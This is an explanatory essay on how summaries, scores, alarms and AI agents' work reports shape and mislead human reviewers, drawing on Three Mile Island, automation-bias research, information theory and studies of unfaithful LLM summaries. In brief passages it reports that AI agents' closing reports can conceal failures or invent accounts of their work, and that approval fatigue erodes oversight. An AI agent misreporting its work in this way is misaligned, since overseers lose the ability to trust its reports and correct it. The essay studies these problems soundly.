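# How the presentation of machine output shapes and misleads human decisions

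## The steps between a machine's output and a human decision

People who make decisions with the help of a computer system seldom read everything it took in or produced. A loan officer sees a credit score instead of ten years of bank records. A manager who missed a two-hour meeting reads a half-page summary. The presentation is the text, number, chart, explanation or report that a person reads in place of the full data or model output. It may come from a programmer who designed the screen layout years ago, or from a language model that wrote a paragraph a few seconds earlier.

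Presentations matter most where institutions rely on a human check. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an automated system. The European Union's AI Act makes it a main safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The person who does the checking (the reviewer) usually works from the presentation, so even a careful reviewer can approve a mistake if the presentation is bad.

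### Five steps

Suppose a hospital uses software to help read mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to screen for breast cancer. One woman's result passes through five steps.

1. The source record is the material the software works from: today's images, and perhaps older ones on file.
2. The model output is what the software computes. For each small region of the image it produces a number for how closely that region resembles the cancers in its training data.
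3. The presentation is what appears on the radiologist's screen. It might be a single score from 1 to 10, with a circle around any region whose number passes a threshold that the manufacturer chose.
4. Reading comes next. The radiologist looks at the score, the circles and the image, perhaps with sixty more women's images to get through that morning, and forms an impression.
5. The decision is to call the woman back for tests or to send her an all-clear.

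A cancer can be missed at any of these points. Dense tissue may hide it from the X-ray, so the source record never contains it. The software may give a low number to a clearly visible tumour. Or the number may be fairly high but just under the threshold, so the screen shows no circle even though the model output contains a warning. The radiologist may then take the missing circle for a normal result. Even a radiologist who reads everything correctly may require too much evidence before recalling the patient.

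A model's accuracy at the second step can therefore be lost by the fifth. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model on its own scored 92%. Most of its advantage was lost between its output and the doctors' answers, but the scores alone don't show at which step.

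This loss does not always occur. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. One plausible reason the loss did not occur here is that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas a doctor who doubts a proposed diagnosis has to reason through the case again.

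Presentations come in several forms, often mixed on one screen. The three lines that an email program puts at the top of a long thread are a summary. A credit rating is a score, and the bars for hourly rain in a weather app are a chart. The list of reasons in a bank's loan refusal letter is an explanation. A work report comes from an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A coding agent's closing message, for example, typically includes a list of the files it changed and a statement that the tests pass. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such reports can conceal failures.

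### Too much to read, and one place to go wrong

Presentations exist because people read slowly and machines produce a great deal. Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

Simon's rule for designers is that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it gives out. A management information system should therefore aim to cut the time managers spend receiving information, rather than supply everything they might need.

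A good summary saves the reader work, at least when nobody has to check it. A reader who must compare it with the original has to read both. AI agents make checking harder. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and ask for permission so often that users stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper calls this "approval fatigue".

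So the presentation is a bottleneck, because everything the machine produces has to pass through the little that a person has time to read. It is also a point of failure. A manager who misreads a good summary of a contract makes one mistake, which a colleague may catch. But if the summary leaves out the penalty clause, every manager who relies on it misses the clause, and a second reader of the same summary doesn't help. They can't tell from the summary that anything is missing, because it looks just like the summary of a contract with no penalty clause.

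The remedies for the two problems can conflict. More reviewers will clear a backlog, but they add little protection if they all read the same faulty page. A shorter presentation saves time, but the decision then depends more on each remaining word or number.

### The light at Three Mile Island

Both problems appeared in the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the plant's two reactors. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

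A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had shut, but it stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Over the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the total. The water escaped through the valve and through a drain line the operators were using because they thought the system was too full.

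The light correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but no instrument on the panel measured the valve's position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts the missing position indicator among the root causes of the accident and states that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy". In terms of the five steps, the valve's position had never entered the source record, but the operators read the presentation as though it had.

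Other instruments did point to a leak. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, thought the valve had opened briefly and the pipe needed time to cool. The pipe had also run warm for some time because of a small leak. Zewe's reasoning was sensible for someone who already believed that the valve had closed. The light had led the crew to that belief, which then gave them a way to explain away better evidence.

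The light was only part of the cause of the accident. A second indirect measure, the gauge for the water level in the pressurizer, misled the operators in the same direction. The pressurizer is a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and its level kept rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. The operators took the high level as proof that the system had plenty of water. Because they had been trained to fear overfilling it, they cut back the emergency supply.

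Meanwhile, the operators had far too much to read. According to Hanover College's class notes, *Three Mile Island*, more than 100 alarms went off in two minutes, while the computer printed one item every four seconds. At that rate, 100 alarms would take nearly seven minutes to print. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said afterwards that the alarm panel gave no useful information and that throwing it away would have been a relief. A faster printer would have reduced the delay, but it would not have fixed the problem with the light.

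Extra people did not help quickly either. Four men handled the first stage of the accident and a senior engineer joined them at about 4:45, yet nobody closed the backup valve until 6:22. Accounts of what prompted them to close it conflict. In one, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked over the telephone whether the valve was shut. In another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. In both, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the night in front of the panel, though one operator also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas.

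### Why watching a machine is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the problem lies deeper than training, in the job that automation leaves to the operator. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, and the operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, plus the duty of watching the machine.

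People are bad at monitoring automatic processes. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade, so an operator who has watched an automatic process for years may be a beginner at running it when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

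Reviewers are also caught in the irony that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. The monitor cannot repeat the computer's work at the computer's speed, and so can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge asks how the monitor is to know which results to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision in the first place, and calls this "an impossible task".

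Bainbridge also saw that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Much machine output now fails without obvious signs. For example, a paragraph containing an invented fact can read as smoothly as a correct one.

Findings from control rooms may only partly carry over to people who read summaries and approve the work of agents. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display where almost nothing changes, while a reviewer with a queue of documents has plenty to do. But in both jobs the event that matters is rare, since most of what the reviewer reads is fine. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues say they think Bainbridge's argument applies fully to AI agents, and that long use of such systems weakens the skills needed for oversight. They describe the evidence on agents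 as still emerging.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the mistakes people make with automation into misuse, which is relying on it too much; disuse, which is neglecting it; and abuse, which is automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who still work in it. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers overlook how many of them even an accurate alarm produces when real faults are rare. If an alarm catches 99% of real faults, goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal cases, and one case in 1,000 is a real fault, then 100,000 cases will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an operator who ignores the alarm whenever it goes off will be right about ten times out of eleven.

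The opposite habit is complacency, in which people pay less attention to a machine because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Complacency therefore seems to come from the shortage of attention Simon described more than from laziness, as a person gives less attention to the part of the job that seems to be going well.

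### Four terms for how people rely on machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. A radiologist makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the software circled a harmless spot, even though the image gave no cause for concern. A radiologist makes an error of omission by passing over a visible tumour because the software circled nothing. This differs from an omission in a summary, which is a fact that matters to the decision and is in the source record but missing from the presentation, though one can cause the other. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and teams show it as well as individuals. Similarly, Sánchez reports a recent trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had taken AI training.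 The rate of these errors varies widely with the task and the design of the experiment.

Anchoring is the pull of the first information a person sees on their later judgements. A high asking price for a house, for example, tends to raise what buyers offer. With AI, the order matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A doctor who would have put the risk of a heart attack at 20% might settle on 40% after seeing a score of 60%. That doctor has not accepted the machine's figure and may feel independent of it. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses first and then treat the system's output as one more item of evidence, but no trial in the review tested this.

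Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the same word for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. A system can be well calibrated in the first sense even if its reader trusts it far too much or far too little.

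Appropriate reliance means following machine advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lee and See give examples of both kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and finally ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

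A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether they rely on a system appropriately. Suppose the system is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who approves every recommendation makes 95 correct decisions and catches none of the five errors. A reviewer who catches all five errors but also overrules five correct recommendations makes 95 correct decisions too. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those each reviewer accepted.

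## What a summary can lose and what it can add

Reviewers can act only on the information they receive, and two theorems limit how much of a source record a presentation can convey. A summary can still be more useful than the full record to a reviewer with limited time or skill. The theorems suggest that summarising can only do harm because they assume a reader with unlimited amounts of both.

### What processing cannot add

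Take an insurance claim that is either honest or fraudulent. Call the truth S, the claim file X and a summary of the file T, and suppose that whoever wrote the summary had only the file to go on. Information theory measures what X reveals about S by how far seeing X reduces uncertainty about S, on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. This quantity is the mutual information of S and X, written I(S; X). The data processing inequality compares it with the same quantity for the summary:

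I(S; T) ≤ I(S; X)

A summary carries no more information about the truth than the file it summarizes. If half of all claims are fraudulent and the file always shows which, the file carries one bit of information about whether a claim is fraudulent. A summary that gives the wrong answer in a random tenth of cases carries only 0.53 bits. To recover the other 0.47, someone has to go back to the file or find new evidence, because a better layout or a cleverer program that works from the summary can't restore what the summary lost.

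In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they support. A garbling of a source is anything produced from that source alone, possibly with some randomness added, so a summary of a file is a garbling of that file. Blackwell's theorem assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each piece of evidence is in each possible situation and always works out the best choice. For this person, one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the stakes, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

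*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) points out that half of the proof is easy. Someone who holds the claim file can write the summary from it, rolling a ten-sided die to decide when to get it wrong, and then do whatever they would have done on reading that summary. Having the file therefore can't leave them worse off than having only the summary. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one source is at least as good as a second for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

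Often, neither of two summaries of the same file is better for every decision. One that keeps the dates is better for judging whether a claim came in on time, and one that keeps the amounts is better for setting the payment. A summary that keeps more of the information in a file can also lead to worse decisions, because it may still omit the part the decision depends on. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible states and two available actions. In one state neither action works, and in each of the others exactly one does. The first source carries about 0.31 bits of information about the state, and the second about 0.66. A person acting on the first source succeeds half the time, but a person acting on the second succeeds only three-eighths of the time, because much of what the second source reveals is whether the state is the one in which neither action works.

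Votes and averages can also lose information. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies Blackwell's theorem to groups of language models that vote or debate, and proves that the outcome is never more informative than the models' combined evidence. Suppose three models put the chance that a scan shows cancer at 55%, 55% and 5%. A screen that displays the majority view will show cancer, by two to one. But if the models have independent evidence and the odds were even beforehand, their estimates combine to a chance of about 7%, because the third model is much surer than the other two. Combining estimates this way beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The assumption of independence is idealised, however, because models trained on overlapping data share evidence, which makes the combined figure overconfident.

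The same reasoning applies to explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction is no use to an ideal reader who already has both. Even the prediction is no use to an ideal reader who has all the inputs. Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that readers don't extract all the information in the inputs, which is a safe assumption about a person looking at an X-ray.

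The ideal reader's score is still useful to an experimenter because no one else can score higher. In a biopsy decision that Guo and colleagues built from hospital records, patient data raised the ideal score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score possible without the data. If the gain had been close to zero, no explanation could have improved the decision, and testing one on doctors would have had little point.

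### What processing can add

Suppose there are 100 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a lamp in another room that is lit when an odd number of them are on. Someone with time to inspect only 99 switches can do no better than guess whether the lamp is lit, because the answer depends on the last one. If they read a note that says "odd", they know it is lit. The note contains no information that wasn't already in the switches, and someone with time to inspect all 100 would learn the same one bit about the lamp from either source. The person in a hurry can learn it only from the note.

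Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a definition. Start with the set V of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to use. For each rule, measure the average surprise when the truth comes out, where surprise is high if the rule gave the truth a low probability. Let H(Y) be the lowest average surprise about an outcome Y that any rule in V achieves without seeing the record, and H(Y | X) the lowest that any rule in V achieves after seeing it. The usable information in the record is the difference:

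usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies, but the inequality can fail if V is limited. The paper's example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information in the classical sense. For a human reader, though, decrypting the message raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the message contains.

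A summary can help even when its writer had no new evidence. When a language model points out that two drugs in a patient's file are dangerous together, a tired doctor may learn a great deal, even though an ideal reader would already have known about the pair.

How much usable information a text contains depends on who is reading it. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured this in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had one language model select listings, then tested how much the text of a listing helped a second model predict the choice. After the release of ChatGPT, the information the second model could use rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible rise. A study with human readers found little or no change. Sellers may have written for machines on purpose or merely copied listings that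 sold well.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a broader version of the puzzle. Mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and the program AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any human from little more than the rules. Yet by the classical measures, both gained almost no information. The paper resolves this by limiting the observer's computing power, then separating the patterns such an observer can learn from the part that looks random to it. It also notes that language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, although the order makes no difference by the classical measure. For a reader with limits, the arrangement of material can matter as well as its content.

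Usable information is still a best case, because it assumes that the reader picks the best rule available to them. The definition also lets the reader ignore the record, so usable information is never negative. But a misleading summary may leave a real reader further from the truth than no summary at all.

The classical theorems and the newer result are both true because they concern different readers. The easy half of Blackwell's proof works because someone who has the file can write the summary and then act on it. In *Beyond Blackwell* (2026), van Rooyen shows that the argument holds even if the decision-maker is barred from using many rules, so long as any rule they can apply to the summary is one they can also apply by summarising the file first. An ideal reasoner can always do this, but a reviewer with 1,000 files and one morning doesn't have time to summarise them. For that reviewer,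 the file is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the summary.

By contrast, the condition still holds under a duty to treat groups equally, but the duty can change which presentation is worth having. Take two risk scores that are each wrong in 10% of cases. The first is wrong equally often in two groups of equal size, while the second is always right about one group and wrong 20% of the time about the other. A decision-maker who sees only the score and has no duty of fairness does equally well with either. Suppose the law requires that people with the same true status have the same chance of each decision, regardless of group. The decision-maker can still use the first score as it is. According to van Rooyen's analysis, a decision-maker given the second score can comply only by ignoring it, and then does no better than a coin toss.

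### A thousand files

Suppose a reviewer is responsible for 1,000 files, and 100 of them contain a detail that should change the decision. The reviewer has time to read 200 files in full. If those are chosen at random, about 20 will contain such a detail, and a reviewer who spots 95% of them will find about 19.

If a summary takes a fifth as long to read as a file, the reviewer could read all 1,000 summaries in the time it takes to read 200 files. The summaries omit the detail in 20 of the 100 files that have one. The reviewer finds 95% of the remaining 80 details, or 76.

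The reviewer therefore finds four times as many details by reading summaries, even though each summary is less complete than its file. The two plans would tie only if the summaries omitted 80% of the details. With unlimited time, reading the full files would be better, because the reviewer could read all of them and find 95 details.

Of the 24 missed details, four are in the summaries and the reviewer overlooked them. The summaries omit the other 20, so no reader of the summaries could find them, however careful or well trained. A reviewer who reads 200 full files knows that 800 are unread, but after reading 1,000 summaries, the same reviewer may feel surer than they should about the 924 files that look clear, 24 of which are not.

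The only way to find the 20 details missing from the summaries is to read some of the originals. A random 100 of the 924 originals would contain about 2.6 of the missed details, and the reviewer would find 2.5 of them. That is a lot of work for a small gain, but it is a better use of time than having a colleague check the same summaries. A colleague who reread all 924 summaries could find at most the four missed details still in them, and would find 3.8 on average if they also spot 95%. In the same time they could read about 185 originals and find 4.6. The 3.8 may well be too high, since the colleague could overlook the same details as the first reader.

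Reading originals is far more useful when the reviewer has some idea where the summaries fail. Suppose the summarising program handles scanned attachments badly, and that 100 of the 924 files have such attachments and contain 15 of the 24 missed details. Reading the originals of those 100 files would turn up about 14 missed details.

| Plan | Details found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 full files, chosen at random | 19 |
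| All 1,000 summaries | 76 |
| All summaries, then a second reading of the 924 that seemed clear | 79.8 |
| All summaries, then 185 originals at random from the 924 | 80.6 |
| All summaries, then the 100 originals with scanned attachments | 90.3 |
| All 1,000 full files | 95 |

Random checks can still show that there is a problem. A sample of 100 originals will turn up at least one missed detail about 93% of the time. The number found also gives a rough estimate of how many remain, which rereading the summaries cannot provide.

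The 20% omission rate and the equal importance of every detail are both assumptions. The next section gives measured rates. If a summariser tends to drop details that don't fit the rest of the file, the 20 missing details may include the most important ones.

### Leaving things out on purpose

A writer who wants the reader to decide well may sometimes have reason to omit things deliberately. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a well-meaning sender and a reader for whom attention takes effort. In its example, a teacher has a student who faces exam questions whose answers are true, false or uncertain. The teacher cares only about the exam score, while the student also wants to limit the effort of studying.

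If there were only two possible answers, the teacher should always provide all the information, because the student would only have to learn which answer is right. With three, the student has to choose what to learn as well as how much, and may save effort in the wrong place. When attention takes moderate effort, the teacher can then raise the score by presenting some questions whose answer is true or false as uncertain. When it takes more effort, the teacher does better to exaggerate, by giving only the positive or the negative side of some uncertain questions. Good intentions therefore don't guarantee a faithful summary, though this result depends on the sender knowing how hard the reader finds it to attend, and a real summariser would usually have to guess.

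A sender with a stake in the outcome has more obvious reasons to be selective. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to get the verdict right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but cannot lie about it, because the judge knows how it works and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

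Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can double that rate with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and sometimes when the defendant is innocent.

Let q be the chance that an innocent defendant gets a result pointing to guilt. Such a result comes up for all of the guilty, who are 0.3 of defendants, and for a share q of the innocent, who are 0.7. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after such a result is

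0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The prosecutor wants the highest q that keeps this fraction at 0.5 or more. That requires 0.7q to be at most 0.3, so the best choice is q = 3/7. The judge then convicts in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the innocent, and clears the other 40. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent. No report contains a false statement, and the judge reasons correctly from each one.

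The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100, and with the investigation the judge is still right in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. When the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict, and the model assumes that the judge then convicts. Without that assumption, the prosecutor could do almost as well with a q slightly below 3/7.

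If more than half of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict by default and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain. The strategy also requires the prosecutor to commit to the investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this commitment is realistic in several settings, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading scale or a drug trial whose design is publicly registered before it starts. Where a sender can't commit, the model still gives an upper limit on what persuasion could achieve.

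A company that sells fraud-detection software makes a similar commitment when it sets the threshold for a red flag before any claims come in. If it earned a fee for each claim the insurer refused, it would have the same reasons as the prosecutor to set the threshold low. Even an insurer that knew the exact error rates could then refuse as many honest claims as fraudulent ones.

### Algorithms that choose which facts to show

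*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) examines how an algorithm should select facts when it has the same goal as the reader. A case has many features, such as the entries in a job application. The algorithm has access to all of them but can show only up to a fixed number. The reader then infers the rest as best they can and decides. The algorithm can only show existing entries, so it can't invent a fact as a language model writing a summary might.

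The model has two kinds of reader, both of whom know how features usually go together. A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value and treats the choice of what to display as arbitrary. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also draws conclusions from what is missing. If a program always highlights criminal records, a sophisticated employer who sees no record mentioned concludes that the applicant has none, while a naive employer still thinks the applicant might have one.

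The best selection for one kind of reader can be very bad for another. Suppose a case has two unrelated features, the first equal to 0 or 1 and the second equal to 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. An algorithm that can show only one feature shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated reader, who takes this rule into account, can always work out both numbers. If the algorithm shows that the first feature is 0, the sum must be odd, so the second must be 9. A naive reader, who ignores the rule, guesses 4.5 for the second feature, halfway between 0 and 9. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, but it would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second feature.

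Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also impractical. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every large case, even when features are yes-or-no and the screen has room for only one. For naive readers, an algorithm can try every possible selection as long as the number of features shown is small. With 43 features and room for three, there are 13,288 selections. With room for ten there are billions, so in practice the algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever helps most.

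When the features are yes-or-no and unrelated to each other, the best rule for naive readers is to show whatever is most surprising. A fixed form instead includes the questions whose answers vary most. It would leave out an allergy that one patient in 100 has, because the answer is nearly always no. A program that selects features separately for each patient can show the allergy only for those who have it.

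The gain can be large. Suppose a very long record consists of yes-or-no items, each with a 10% chance of being a yes, and the screen has room for about a tenth of them. Showing a fixed selection leaves an average squared error of 0.081 per item. Showing the yeses instead cuts this to about 0.009 for a naive reader, who still gives every hidden item a 10% chance of being a yes. For a sophisticated reader, who realises the hidden items are all noes, the error falls almost to zero.

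Guo and Spiess then ran a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. The simulated reader had to estimate each home's price and other characteristics from the features shown. Errors were scaled so that showing no features gave an error of 1. A fixed list of ten features gave an error of 0.385, ten features selected for each home gave 0.160, and all 43 features gave 0.236. An algorithm that could stop adding features when another would increase the error typically showed 25 and gave an error of 0.132.

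The algorithm chose what to display using the owner's own valuation of each home, which it could not display. It could therefore pick features that would steer the reader towards the right price, so its advantage does not show that people should see less. When nobody knows the price yet, an algorithm would have to work from an estimate, and its advantage would probably shrink. The one simple rule in the study that ignored the price, showing the features furthest from average, did worse than the fixed list at every length reported, with an error of 0.460 at ten features. That rule also ignored how features go together, so its result does not show that a better rule without the price would fail.

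Taking the selection rule into account did not help simulated readers with the housing data either. With three features selected for each home, readers who did so had an error of 0.264, slightly higher than the 0.249 for naive readers. On artificial homes that matched their assumptions exactly, they did much better than naive readers. Guo and Spiess attribute the worse result on real homes to the mismatch between those assumptions and the data, since a reader who draws conclusions from what a summary leaves out needs an accurate idea of what it would normally include.

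No people took part in the study. Real readers are likely to be naive about some omissions and alert to others, and they may not share the algorithm's assumptions about what is typical. The main model also assumes that the algorithm and the reader have the same goal, and leaves conflicts of interest to later work. An estate agent's program could follow the same rule of showing only true features and still choose the ten that make a house look most expensive.

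## How machine-written summaries differ from their sources

A language model writes a summary one word or word fragment at a time. It takes the document and an instruction, such as a request for one paragraph, and computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. The process doesn't require the model to list the facts in the document or mark the ones it has used, so a summary normally comes with no record of what it leaves out.

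Models write fluently because developers train them on enormous amounts of finished prose and then adjust them towards answers that people rate highly. Their sentences are therefore smooth whether or not they have kept to the document. When a model drops a point, it leaves no gap in the text, whereas a person who dozed through part of a meeting may leave one in the minutes.

A summary can therefore read well without being faithful to its source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate summaries by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them which were which. On a five-point scale, the raters scored the GPT and Claude summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence. But they scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness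 and faithfulness. Someone who has only the summary can judge how well it reads, which is where these models do best, but cannot check it against the source.

### Six kinds of departure

Suppose an engineer writes a forty-page report on a road bridge, and a council officer reads a half-page summary of it.

The summary might give 2019 as the year of the last inspection when the report contains no such date. Researchers often call such invented content hallucination. (AI agents can also invent accounts of their own work.) An invented detail may happen to be true, but the officer can't rely on it.

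The summary would contain an omission if it left out a cracked bearing that the engineer describes on page 31 and that the council needs to know about.

A framing change shifts the tone or emphasis. The engineer's "serviceable but deteriorating" might become "serviceable, with some wear". Each word is defensible, but the officer is less likely to find money for repairs.

A model may give too much weight to the start of a text. If a report on a bridge opens with the bridge's history and the good state of its road surface, these may fill half the summary. This does little harm with a news article, where the main points usually come first.

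When a summary drops a source's qualifications, it makes the claim more certain or broader than it was. For example, shortening "Salt may have caused the corrosion in the two spans we examined" to "salt caused the corrosion" removes both the doubt and the limit to two spans.

Finally, a summary can lose minority views. If four of five engineers recommend repairs and the fifth wants the bridge closed, the officer may read only that the engineers recommend repairs. The risk is greater when a model summarises many documents at once. A summary of 500 kettle reviews may accurately convey that customers like the kettle but omit the three who saw it catch fire. If some of the reviews are fake and repeat one another, a search for common themes gives them extra weight.

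The kinds overlap. Dropping the fifth engineer's opinion is also an omission, and it makes the whole report sound calmer.

### How researchers measure departures

One method of checking a summary is to split it into small claims. For example, "The bridge, which dates from 1962, needs a new deck" contains two claims, one about the date and one about the deck. A person or a second model looks for support for each claim, and the score is the share of claims with support.

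How human summaries compare with machine-written ones depends on whether they are checked against the source alone or also against outside knowledge. A human writer may explain that a bearing lets a bridge expand in the heat, which is true, but a check against the source alone counts it as an invention if the report doesn't mention it. Liu and colleagues therefore used four tools that split summaries into claims and check them using outside knowledge. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models', on scales from 0 to 1. When checked against the source alone, human summaries scored below the models' average on one of the five collections of texts, the one whose instructions invited writers to explain technical terms.

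Checking a summary against outside knowledge can miss a different kind of error. If a patient tells a doctor something mistaken, a faithful summary of the consultation has to keep the mistake, but a summary that corrected it without saying so would pass the check.

Researchers measure changes in framing by using a classifier to label each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, then counting how often the labels differ. This method is easy to run but coarse, because a text that mixes praise and complaint gets only one label.

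A third approach is to test whether the summary keeps the key facts. Someone who understands the decision lists the facts it depends on, or writes questions that the source answers, and then counts how many of those facts or answers a reader could get from the summary alone.

Only this last approach deals directly with omissions, and it takes the most work. A checker can compare a false claim in the summary with the source, but to find an omission, the checker has to go through the source and decide which of its hundreds of facts belonged in the summary. People will disagree about that, because a councillor deciding whether to close the bridge needs to know about the cracked bearing and a local historian doesn't.

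Scoring a summary by the share of its claims that are true can reward omission. Say the council needs eight facts. A summary with ten claims, one of them false, might contain seven of the eight and score 90%. A summary with two true claims scores 100%, though it might contain only one of the facts. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, compared existing benchmarks for faithful summarising and found that they test for fabricated content, but none measures the suppression of source content.

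### Changes of tone, and their effect on shoppers

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often summaries changed the framing of their sources or gave too much weight to the start. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. On average, the summaries differed in tone from their sources in 26.42% of cases and favoured the start in 10.12%, but both rates varied widely.

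| Model | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Start favoured: reviews | Start favoured: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

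All six models are small or old by the standards of 2026. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the tone, and its labels matched reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time in a check on 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, it would register a change in about 15% of cases where the tone had stayed the same. The true rate is probably lower, because the model will often mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, but some of the changes in the table are likely to be labelling errors.

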